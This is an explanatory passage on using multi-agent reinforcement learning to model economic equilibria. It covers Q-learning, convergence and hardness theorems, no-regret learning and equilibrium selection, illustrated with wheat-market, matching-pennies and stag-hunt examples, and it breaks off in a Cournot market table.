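# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and economic equilibrium: what learned policies can and cannot say about real markets

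## Economic equilibrium, learning agents and the case for joining them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Since the early 2020s, economists and computer scientists have used it to model households, firms, central banks and governments in simulated economies. They treat the behaviour the agents learn as an answer to an economic question, such as what competing sellers will charge or how much people will work under a new tax. This interpretation relies on the much older idea of economic equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, given what everybody else is doing.

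### Equilibrium in a small market

Suppose two growers sell wheat in a town. If they bring a total of Q tonnes to market, buyers will pay 100 − Q dollars per tonne. Producing q tonnes costs a grower q² dollars, so each extra tonne costs more than the one before (roughly 2q dollars for the last one).

Suppose each grower assumes it cannot influence the price. At a price p, a grower expands production until the last tonne costs as much to grow as it sells for. Each therefore produces q = p/2 tonnes, and together they supply p tonnes. Buyers want 100 − p tonnes, so supply matches demand at a price of 50, where each grower produces 25 tonnes and makes a profit of 625. This is a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices and choices at which markets clear and each agent takes prices as given.

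Two growers do influence the price, though. If one stays at 25 tonnes, the other can cut back to 18.75, which pushes the price up to 56.25 and raises its own profit from 625 to about 703. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response, meaning the behaviour that earns it the most given what all the others do. In the wheat market, this happens when each grower produces 20 tonnes. The price is then 60, each grower makes a profit of 800, and neither can gain by changing its output alone.

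The gap between these two equilibria shrinks as the number of sellers grows. If the same land is divided among a hundred growers, the Nash price falls to about 50.25. In the mean-field limit, where there are so many agents that no single one affects the aggregates, the gap disappears. This is why models of whole economies can usually assume that households take prices as given.

Wheat also takes a season to grow, so growers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. John Muth used a market like this to introduce rational expectations in 1961, and Moll (2025) retells the example in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*. As before, growers take the price as given. If they expect a price of pᵉ, they plant for pᵉ tonnes, the weather adds or removes u tonnes, and the market price is 100 − pᵉ − u. Suppose u averages zero. A higher expected price leads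 growers to plant more, which lowers the actual price, so if they all expect 70, they receive 30 on average. Rational expectations is the assumption that agents' forecasts match the probabilities the model generates, and here only a forecast of 50 does so. The weather will still make that forecast wrong in most years, but growers could not have predicted the direction of the error.

In his 1992 lectures, *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, Sargent splits the assumption into two requirements, that individuals act rationally and that their perceptions of the environment agree with each other. The second is more demanding because it credits the people in the model with knowledge that the economist studying them lacks and must estimate from data.

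Economists have therefore defined weaker kinds of equilibrium. Suppose good weather tends to persist, so that a surplus of 10 tonnes this year means 5 extra tonnes next year on average. Growers with rational expectations allow for this and forecast a price of 47.5. Growers who follow only the long-run average price still expect 50, plant too much, and receive 45 on average in the year after such a surplus. Over many years the good and bad spells cancel, so their forecast of 50 is right on average, and no other fixed forecast would be more accurate. They are in a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which agents forecast from limited information and their forecasts fit the outcomes as well as that information allows. Moll suggests this kind may be the relevant one for large models, where agents who watch a few prices cannot reach full rational expectations.

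Economists use equilibria to make predictions, compare government policies and measure welfare. Given the demand curve and the growers' costs, the theory predicts a price, and under rational expectations it also predicts the growers' beliefs, so nobody has to measure them. In 1980 Robert Lucas described the task of his field as writing a computer program that takes rules for economic policy as input and produces the resulting economic statistics as output. A tax of 10 dollars per tonne on the growers raises the competitive price from 50 to 55 and the Nash price from 60 to 64. These forecasts differ only because the equilibrium concepts do. Adding the growers' profits to what buyers gain from paying less than they would have been willing to pay gives 2,500 dollars in the competitive equilibrium and 2,400 in the Nash equilibrium, so market power costs this town 100 dollars a season.

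All of this describes a market after everyone has adjusted. Sargent points out that such theories are most likely to work in situations that people have met many times before. Economists who advised Eastern European governments after 1989 knew a good deal about how an established market economy works but had virtually no theory of the transition to one.

### Markov games and learning by trial and error

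Most economic decisions repeat, and current choices affect later conditions. A Markov game models this as a game played over time, in which the current state and the agents' joint actions determine rewards and the next state. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, model a small national economy this way. Each step lasts a quarter of a year. Households observe wages, prices, the tax rate, the interest rate and their own savings, then choose how many hours to work at each firm and how much to buy. Firms set wages and prices, a central bank sets the interest rate, and a government sets the income tax and gives back part of the revenue. No agent observes the full state, so the game is partially observable.

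In this literature, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, so a household has one just as a finance ministry does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists several words that mean different things in the two fields, the most telling of which is "model". An economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while a reinforcement learning researcher's model consists of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a reward function, with no equilibrium concept.

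Each agent in a Markov game tries to maximise its discounted reward, which is the sum of its rewards in all periods, with a reward t periods away multiplied by βᵗ. The discount factor β is a number below one. Dwarakanath and colleagues set β to 0.99 per quarter, so a reward ten years away counts for about two thirds as much as the same reward today.

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy from experience. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the discounted reward an agent will collect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest number and now and then a random one, since it can learn nothing about actions it never tries. After each step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new state s′, and corrects the table:

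Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + β × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here α is the step size, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state. Say a program runs one of the two wheat farms, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Last season's price was 60, and in that state the table's entry for "produce 20 tonnes" is 7,000. The program produces 20 tonnes, earns 800, and arrives in a state whose highest entry is 7,500. The target is 800 + 0.9 × 7,500 = 7,550. That is 550 above the old entry, and the update adds a tenth of this error, so the new entry is 7,055.

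Economists were using the same arithmetic long before they took an interest in reinforcement learning. Moll shows that when an agent forecasts a price by averaging past prices, the new estimate is also the old one plus a step size times the distance to the target. The step size can determine whether prices settle. If the wheat growers start by expecting 70 and there are no weather shocks, the price comes out at 30. If they then always expect last year's price to return, they plant little, the price jumps to 70, and the market swings between 30 and 70 forever. If they instead average all the prices they have seen, then after 30 and 70 they expect 50, receive 50, and stay there, which is the rational expectation, even though they have never seen the demand curve.

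Reinforcement learning needs only such samples of experience. The classical alternative, dynamic programming, requires the full probabilities and rewards and updates every state in each sweep. Rawat acknowledges that learning from samples converges more slowly, depends on settings that the researcher must tune, and can produce a poor policy with no visible sign of failure. Where dynamic programming is feasible, it generally matches or beats the learned solution in the survey's simulations.

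A table cannot list every state when states include quantities such as savings that can take any value, so most economic applications use neural networks. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. With parameter sharing, many agents use a single network, which takes each agent's characteristics, such as skill, as part of its input so that agents can still behave differently.

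Everything so far works for one learner in a stable world. With several learners, the common practice is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment, although they are learning too. While the rival farm produces 20 tonnes, producing 20 tonnes every season is worth 800 / (1 − 0.9) = 8,000, and the table entry gradually approaches 8,000. Then the rival learns to produce 25 tonnes. The same action now earns 700 a season, and its value falls to 7,000. The first farm adapts, which changes the rival's problem in turn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026) note in *JaxMARL-BC* that the convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer apply once the environment keeps changing in this way, and proofs that independent learners reach an equilibrium exist only for special cases.

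### What economists hope to gain

The main reason for economists to use learning agents despite these weaknesses is that models with many different people are very hard to solve by the usual methods.

Moll illustrates the difficulty with a household that is considering a mortgage and wants to forecast interest rates. In a competitive model, the interest rate depends on total saving, which depends on the whole distribution of wealth and income because rich and poor households save differently. Two economies with the same interest rate today but different distributions of wealth can have different rates tomorrow, so a household with rational expectations must forecast the entire distribution to forecast one price. On a computer, that may mean tracking about 100,000 numbers when the household cares about only two, the wage and the interest rate. Specialists call the resulting equation the "Master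 equation" or, less formally, the "Monster equation". A well-known shortcut, which Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published in 1998, has households forecast from a summary of the distribution, such as average wealth.

Moll draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the computations are so demanding that questions about financial crises, where large shocks and feedback matter most, stay largely out of reach. The second is that ordinary households are surely not solving the equation if the best available methods struggle with it. A traditional economist could reply that people may behave *as if* they had solved it, much as the wheat growers reached 50 by taking averages, but this requires some learning process that gets people there, and nobody can assume that one does in a complicated economy. Moll would keep the assumptions that households optimise and markets clear, and replace only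 the rational forecasts of prices. Reinforcement learning is one of several candidate replacements, and Moll calls the case for them speculative.

*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) applies a version of this. Its households know how their own income and savings evolve, and learn about prices from simulated histories. In the Krusell-Smith economy, their behaviour comes close to the rational expectations solution. However, the paper presents its algorithm as a way to solve models, and expressly not as a realistic account of how people form expectations.

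A different group of economists stopped solving for equilibrium decades ago. They build agent-based models (ABMs), simulations of many individual agents that traditionally follow rules written by the modeller. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, give the example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% whenever its inventory exceeds a target. Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes a rule in which house sellers ask about 5% more than comparable houses sold for, cut the price by about 10% if nobody has bought after a month or so, and repeat. Such rules take little computation, so an ABM can include millions of agents who all differ from one another.

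The usual complaint against agent-based models (ABMs) is that their behavioural rules are arbitrary. Critics call this problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality", a phrase that, according to Moll, later authors adapted from Christopher Sims's 1980 "wilderness of disequilibrium economics". Sargent explains that assuming equilibrium settles many of the researcher's choices in advance, because everyone in the model optimises within an environment that everyone understands. Without that common understanding, the researcher has to choose among a great many plausible replacements. Farmer, a leading advocate of ABMs, concedes that the rules are necessarily ad hoc, but points out that modellers can base them on surveys, laboratory experiments or data on past decisions.

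MARL looks like a middle way between these camps. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) argue for this approach in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. (RBC stands for real business cycle, a standard family of macroeconomic models.) They set a household's reward in each period to log c + b × log(1 − ℓ), where c is consumption, ℓ is the share of time spent working, and b sets how much leisure matters. They don't specify how much to save. Households learn a saving rule in training, and those with different productivity can learn different rules. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) did something similar with firms in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*. They added learning firms to an existing ABM whose firms follow a trend-chasing rule of thumb, and the learning firms came to earn higher profits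 than the rule-followers.

Learned behaviour is also attractive for studying government policy. A hand-written rule stays the same when the tax law changes unless the modeller rewrites it, but real people may change what they do. This is the concern behind the Lucas critique, the argument that behaviour estimated under one policy may change when that policy changes. Farmer proposes training the agents under the old policy, training them again under the new one, and comparing the results.

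This removes some of the modeller's arbitrary choices, but not all of them. An objective such as "consumption and leisure are good" is easier to defend than a 5% markdown, and it needs fewer invented numbers. But the researcher still chooses the learning algorithm, what each agent observes, how much it explores and when training stops. These choices hardly matter if training finds the true optimum, but then the model is back near the standard theory. If training falls short, the way it falls short depends on them, so two teams could agree on every household's preferences and still get different results. Farmer acknowledges that many learning algorithms are possible and that nobody yet knows which of them best resemble people, though he also thinks they often lead to similar behaviour. Rawat's evidence that small details of implementation can decide whether an algorithm converges at all is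 a reason to doubt that this holds in general.

Montagnani and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of MARL in macroeconomics partly to long training times and partly to the lack of a common reference point with the models economists already trust. Their simulator largely removes the first obstacle for models like theirs. It trains an economy of 500 households in about 36 seconds, compared with over seven hours for the earlier implementation of the same model, and can handle 200,000 households.

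### Why learning agents need equilibrium concepts

Dwarakanath and colleagues argue that economics can also help with a problem in machine learning. Independent learning lets agents increase their rewards at the same time, but it does not check whether any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Without that check, researchers cannot tell whether the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium when training ends. Dwarakanath and colleagues found no earlier study of MARL in economic simulations that had examined how the training method affects whether agents reach one.

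The wheat market shows how easy the mistake is. Suppose two programs have trained for a long time and both now produce 25 tonnes every season. Profits are flat at 625, so a chart of rewards looks converged, but it doesn't show that either program could earn about 78 more by cutting back to 18.75 tonnes. That figure is the program's regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by switching policy while the others kept theirs.

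The choice of training method can also change the economic conclusion. Dwarakanath and colleagues trained a simulated economy of two households and two firms twice, once with independent learning and once with PSRO, a method that repeatedly computes best responses and looks for a Nash equilibrium among the policies found so far. One household was more skilled than the other at one of the firms. Under independent learning the two households worked similar hours, but under PSRO the less skilled household worked longer, so the two methods gave different answers about how skill affects working time. An economy this small provides little evidence of how often such disagreements occur.

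However, equilibrium is not always the right standard for describing people. Farmer recalls learning as a child that the second player in noughts and crosses can always force a draw, after which the game became boring and everyone stopped playing. Nobody has found a Nash equilibrium for chess, so a theory that assumes players are in one is of no use. Real markets lie somewhere between these two games, and a policy profile that fails a test for Nash equilibrium might still describe a complicated market quite well, but this would have to be shown by matching it to evidence about behaviour. Even then, economists could not assume that the conclusions they draw from equilibrium, such as the effect of the wheat tax or the 100 dollars lost to market power, also hold for that profile.

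### Three questions about a learned result

A learned policy profile is the set of policies, one per agent, that exists when training stops. Its value as evidence about an economy depends on three separate questions.

Learning agents' policies may stop changing, or they may keep reacting to each other, as the wheat growers' did between 30 and 70. Steady totals don't show which has happened. Axtell and Farmer note that agents in a simulation can keep adjusting their behaviour indefinitely, and in a large population those adjustments may cancel out in the averages. A researcher can also produce stability artificially by shrinking the step size until the policies stop changing.

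Whether a result is an equilibrium of the simulated economy depends on the kind of equilibrium. Two growers who produce 25 tonnes each are in a competitive equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Growers who always expect 50 may be in a restricted perceptions equilibrium and still miss information they could have got from the weather. Many games also have several equilibria of the same kind, which raises the problem of equilibrium selection, or determining which one the agents reach and whether another run of the same program would have reached a different one.

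Training cannot settle whether a simulated economy resembles a real one, because that depends on what the modeller put into the simulation. Dwarakanath and colleagues took their possible wages from US labour statistics, starting at the federal minimum of 7.25 dollars an hour, and they still recommend their simulator for qualitative analysis rather than forecasting. Even if the two wheat growers played their Nash equilibrium exactly, the price of 60 would be a poor guide to the price in a town where growers can store the harvest until spring.

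## What theory says about whether learning reaches an equilibrium

Two wheat growers who each keep adjusting output to raise their own profit will reach the Nash equilibrium. If they produce q₁ and q₂ tonnes, the first grower's profit is q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁², which rises by 100 − 4q₁ − q₂ dollars for each extra tonne. Gradient ascent is a learning rule that multiplies this slope by a small step size and adds the result to the current output. Policy-gradient methods do the same with estimated slopes. If both growers start at 25 tonnes and use a step size of 0.05, the slope is −25, so each cuts output to 23.75 tonnes the next season, then to about 22.8. After ten seasons they are within 0.3 tonnes of the equilibrium output of 20.

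Researchers have spent about seven decades looking for a practical learning rule that works this well in every game. They have not found one, and have proved several theorems about why it is so difficult.

### The same rule in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both show heads with probability one half.

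Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of showing heads. The first player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so its slope in p is 4(q − ½), and the slope of the second player's payoff in q is −4(p − ½). Suppose they start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, again with a step size of 0.05. The second player takes advantage of the extra heads by showing more tails, and q falls to 0.48. The first player then shows more tails too, and p falls to 0.596. The two probabilities keep circling the equilibrium, and each lap takes about 32 steps.

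They also move further away. Write x for p − ½ and y for q − ½. One step turns x into x + 0.2y and y into y − 0.2x, and the squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(x + 0.2y)² + (y − 0.2x)² = 1.04 × (x² + y²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.04, or about 2%, at every step. After 64 steps it has risen from 0.1 to 0.35. On the 86th step q reaches its limit of 1, and from then on the players circle near the edges of the range.

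Over the first 64 steps, however, p averages 0.50 and q averages 0.52, both close to the equilibrium. This happens because a surplus of heads from one player keeps pushing the other player's probability in one direction until the surplus reverses. A researcher who reported the policies at the end of training instead of these averages would be reporting an arbitrary point on the spiral.

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. If the players divide the step size by the number of steps taken so far, they complete less than half a lap in a million steps. On a chart their policies would appear to have converged, but they would be about 3% further from equilibrium than when they started.

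A different learning rule solves the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists several algorithms that provably converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. One is optimistic mirror descent. In matching pennies, each player follows twice the current slope minus the previous one, and so anticipates the other's next move. With the same step size of 0.05, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2% a step.

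### No-regret learning and what it reaches on average

The good behaviour of the averages is an instance of a more general result about algorithms that learn from hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, measures an agent's performance over n rounds by comparing it with the best single action:

hindsight regret = (1/n) × ( payoff from the best fixed action − payoff actually earned )

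Both payoffs are totals over all n rounds, against the moves the other players really made. An algorithm is no-regret if this quantity vanishes as n grows, whatever the others do. (The regret in a deviation test is different, because it concerns the final policies and not the history of play.)

Exponential weights, a standard example, picks actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with what each action would have earned so far. For k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline shows that its expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3% of the largest possible payoff. Reinforcement learning agents usually observe only the payoff of the action they took. For that case, the best bound Hartline quotes is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), or about 13% in the same example. The randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict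 each action could make it a mistake.

When all players learn this way, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, known to the players, from which a mediator draws one combination and privately recommends to each player its part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player could do better, on average, by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action. If the mediator draws at random from the n rounds already played, following the recommendations earns a player exactly its average payoff from those rounds, and ignoring them earns the average that the fixed action would have earned in the same rounds. The condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the same inequality as the condition for no hindsight regret.

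Coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' actions to be correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1, and a tie costs both players 6. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability, tie a third of the time, and lose 2 a round on average. Suppose instead that the first player shows scissors and the second paper in half the rounds, and they swap in the other half. They never tie, so each averages 0. Against the same opposing moves, a player would have averaged 0 by always playing rock, −2.5 by always playing scissors, and −3.5 by always playing paper. Neither player has hindsight regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

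This is still an odd outcome for rational players. Whenever one shows paper, the other shows scissors, and the first would have won with rock. Hindsight regret misses this because it only compares a player's results with those from playing one action every round. Swap regret is a stricter measure of whether a player would have gained by replacing each of its actions with some other action, such as playing rock whenever it played paper. If no player has swap regret, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium but can still differ from a Nash equilibrium. So an economist who knows only that agents have no hindsight regret cannot assume that they earn their Nash payoffs, which in this game differ from their actual payoffs by 2 per player per round.

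Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because the players' average strategies under no-regret learning approach a Nash equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues point out that actual play may still cycle or become chaotic. Researchers who train neural networks normally keep the final networks, which a guarantee about average play does not cover.

### Why no known method works in every game

One obstacle to reaching an equilibrium is the computation it may require. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with three or more players is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng soon extended this to two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although nobody knows a fast way to find it. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for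 every problem in the class.

In a shorter article with the same title, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou define the class through a problem about following a path. The path runs through a network of 2ⁿ junctions joined by one-way roads, with at most one road into each junction and at most one road out. You start at a junction with a road out but no road in, and you have to find another dead end. One must exist, because your road has to end somewhere. But you only have a program that looks up the neighbours of one junction at a time. Following the road could take exponentially many steps, and nobody has found a reliably faster method.

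Most experts believe, but nobody has proved, that PPAD problems are hard. If they are, no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game, because a group of learning agents is itself carrying out a computation. The 2009 paper applies this to markets: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." The result also covers approximate equilibria, in which agents could still gain a little by deviating, if the permitted gain is small enough. It does not rule out slow convergence, or fast convergence in particular games.

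Markov games are at least as hard, because a one-shot game is a Markov game with a single state, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes. Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium helps less than it does in one-shot games, where a computer can find one easily. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) considers stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on how many periods have passed. It proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PPAD) with only two players who take turns. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so the problem becomes finding a Nash equilibrium.

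That proof left open whether turn-taking caused the difficulty. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2026) shows that it did not, because the problem remains PPAD-complete when both players act in every state, each has only two actions, and one player alone determines how the state changes. Both hardness results are best supported for equilibria that must hold from every state. If the equilibria only have to hold on average from the starting state, hardness at a fixed margin of error depends on a further conjecture.

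Policies that also depend on the date are easier to find. In a model with a last period, a computer can solve that period first and work backwards. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also give a method for learning such policies from experience. The data it needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the agents must share a source of random numbers. Economists who simulate an economy with no final date usually want stationary policies, though, and the hardness results apply to those.

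Another obstacle is that learners may not know each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learning is uncoupled by design. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process converges to Nash equilibrium in every game if it runs smoothly in continuous time, without randomness or any memory beyond the current strategies. This holds even within a family of nearly identical games that each have a single equilibrium, and whether or not players try to increase their payoffs.

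An example from Hart and Mas-Colell shows why learning can fail to reach equilibrium when players do not know each other's payoffs. Three players sit around a table, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise evenly between their two actions. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can shift the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51 while the others still randomise evenly. A process that always finds the equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 0.51 in this new game. But player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where it should return to 0.50. The same argument applies to 0.49 or 0.52, and to the other two players. No player corrects its own deviation while the others randomise evenly, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that this makes the equilibrium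 unstable.

In a parallel result for competitive equilibrium, Saari and Simon showed in 1978 that natural price-adjustment processes cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium prices if, for example, each good's price responds only to conditions in its own market.

Randomness and memory weaken the 2003 theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember only the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists. Reinforcement learning agents also explore at random, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But methods known to find Nash equilibria in general games resemble a blind search, in which players guess strategies and check whether they form an equilibrium, which can take exponentially long.

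*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that for some games, no learning process of a certain kind is guaranteed to lead players to a Nash equilibrium, even if it can use everything about the game, including every player's payoffs. The theorem covers processes that are continuous, involve no randomness, and never move players away from a Nash equilibrium. There must also be a measure of progress that keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

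The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A process that met these conditions would have to pull the whole space of strategies onto that loop, which is impossible for much the same reason that you cannot pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

Such games are very rare, since almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For almost all other games, Milionis and colleagues describe a process that does converge, in which the players move directly toward a precomputed equilibrium. This is hardly learning, and the problem of computing the equilibrium remains. They also prove a version of their impossibility result for approximate equilibria. It applies to a wider set of games but needs the stronger assumption that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

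Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, suspect that computation is the real obstacle to convergence. They conjecture that if a process converged to Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were easy to compute, then every PPAD problem would be easy to solve. They prove related results for two families of processes, but the general conjecture is open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it. Researchers still don't know whether any practical learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

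Some equilibria are easy to compute but impossible for common algorithms to learn. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study correlated equilibria in which each player could have earned just as much by sticking to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. A computer can find such an equilibrium quickly, but learning agents can miss it because they earn more than any one fixed action would have earned them.

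Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds with three actions. The actions yield 0.5, −1 and 0 per round in the first 500 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in the rest. A learner with no swap regret has to play the first action throughout the first half, because conditions might never change, and it earns 250. In the second half it can keep playing the first action for at most 250 rounds. After that, it would have done better to play the third action every time it played the first. It must then play the second action for at least 250 rounds, so it finishes with at least 250, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0.

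Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct games in which an ordinary learning opponent creates similar conditions. The opponent can be any algorithm that abandons a slightly worse action gradually, such as exponential weights or gradient ascent. Average play then stays a fixed distance from every equilibrium of this kind, and so from every Nash equilibrium. Unlike the hardness results, this result requires no unproved assumption about computation. However, the game that causes the failure can differ for each length of play.

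### Games in which learning does converge

The wheat market has two properties that make learning easier. It is a potential game, meaning that there is a single function whose change always equals the gain of whichever player moved. For the two growers, this function is

100(q₁ + q₂) − 2q₁² − 2q₂² − q₁q₂

Each grower who raises its own profit also raises this function, so with small enough steps they are all climbing the same hill.

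The market is also monotone, which roughly means that the players' adjustments do not, on balance, push them away from equilibrium. If the growers' outputs differ from 20 by x and y, their slopes are −4x − y and −4y − x. Multiplying each deviation by its slope and adding the results gives −(4x² + 2xy + 4y²), which is always negative away from equilibrium, so together the adjustments point back towards it. In matching pennies the same sum is 4xy − 4xy = 0. The slopes there point neither inwards nor outwards, and taking steps of finite size is enough to send the players outwards. (In general, a game is monotone if the corresponding sum between any two strategy profiles is never positive.)

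Convergence results also exist for some familiar markets. Hartline, Wang and Zhang cite proofs that a common class of no-regret algorithms reaches a Nash equilibrium in repeated first-price auctions if at least two bidders tie for the highest valuation, with extensions to some models of price competition. These proofs do not cover Q-learning, so its behaviour in pricing games needs separate evidence.

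Learning does not necessarily become easier in the mean-field limit. No single agent can disturb the others, but they all learn at the same time and can move together. Suppose 40 growers, each with the same costs as before, sell in the town and use gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05. If they all produce slightly too much, they all cut back at once and overshoot, and the swings grow by about 15% a season until some growers' output hits zero. Two growers converged with the same step size. Whether independent learning converges to mean-field equilibria in stochastic games is an open problem, according to Gabriele and colleagues.

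### Which equilibrium the agents reach

If a game has several equilibria, knowing that learning converges to an equilibrium is not enough to predict which one the players will reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

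In a stag hunt, if a hunter expects the other to choose stag with probability π, stag is worth 4π and hare is worth 3, so stag is better only if π is above 0.75. The stag hunt is a potential game, and gradient ascent with small steps converges from almost every starting point. It reaches the stag equilibrium if the hunters' initial probabilities of choosing stag add up to more than 1.5, and the hare equilibrium if they add up to less. If a researcher draws the starting probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, seven runs in eight will end with hare.

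Learning speeds also affect which equilibrium the hunters reach. Suppose one hunter initially believes the other will hunt stag with probability 0.8, while the other starts at 0.5, so the first hunts stag and the second hunts hare. Each then moves their estimate part of the way towards 1 if the other hunted stag, or towards 0 if the other hunted hare. If both move 10% of the way, their estimates become 0.72 and 0.55, and both hunt hare from then on. If the first moves 5% of the way and the second 60%, their estimates become 0.76 and 0.80, and both hunt stag from then on.

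Reinforcement learning often adds its own bias toward one equilibrium. Many training schedules begin with almost random actions and gradually reduce exploration. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3, so both agents learn to prefer hare before exploration fades. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same schedule. A researcher using the stag hunt to model firms whose investments pay off only when others invest too might conclude that low investment was inevitable, when the exploration schedule had produced it.

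Some processes never settle on one equilibrium. *α-Rank* reports that in an evolutionary model of the battle of the sexes, another coordination game, populations spend equal time in each of the two coordinated outcomes and almost none in between.

### What the theorems leave open about economic models

The impossibility results concern methods that must work for every game in a large class, so a single game where they fail is enough to prove the results. They do not show that these methods fail in any particular model of an economy. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games appears to be efficient in practice, even though its worst-case running time is exponential. But Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies that suggest chaotic learning is typical in general games, so the problem may not be limited to contrived examples.

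The positive results are also hard to apply to simulated economies. A modeller can check by hand that two wheat growers are playing a potential game. It is much harder to check this for thousands of households that use neural-network policies and have only partial information about the economy, and nobody has a general proof that covers such a simulation.

Checking a proposed equilibrium is easier than finding one. When the other agents' stationary policies are fixed after training, an agent that observes the full state faces a single-agent problem, which existing methods can solve efficiently. A researcher can therefore test whether an agent could gain by changing its policy, even when no theorem guarantees that learning will converge. Agents that observe only a few prices and their own savings are harder to check, because their best response may depend on everything they have observed so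 far.

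## How learning agents can solve a different problem from the one in the economic model

If learning converges, the agents have solved the problem the simulation gave them, which may differ from the problem in the economist's model. Textbook households and firms take prices as given. A learning agent discovers the effects of its actions by trial and error, and if they move a price, it learns to exploit this. Learning agents also usually observe much less than agents with rational expectations. Either difference can lead well-trained agents to policies that do not form the equilibrium the economist meant.

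### Market power and the number of firms

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose they sell a total of Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars, and each unit costs 1 dollar to make. Firms that take the price as given produce more whenever it is above 1 dollar, so the price ends up at 1 dollar and no firm makes a profit.

A firm that accounts for its own effect on the price stops expanding earlier. Each extra unit earns the price minus the cost, but it also lowers the price of all the units the firm was already selling. A firm selling q units therefore gains from expanding only while its profit per unit is above q dollars. With n identical firms, each sells 9/(n + 1) units, and the price is 1 + 9/(n + 1) dollars.

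| Firms | Price | Total output | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 8.57 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 8.91 | 0.79 |
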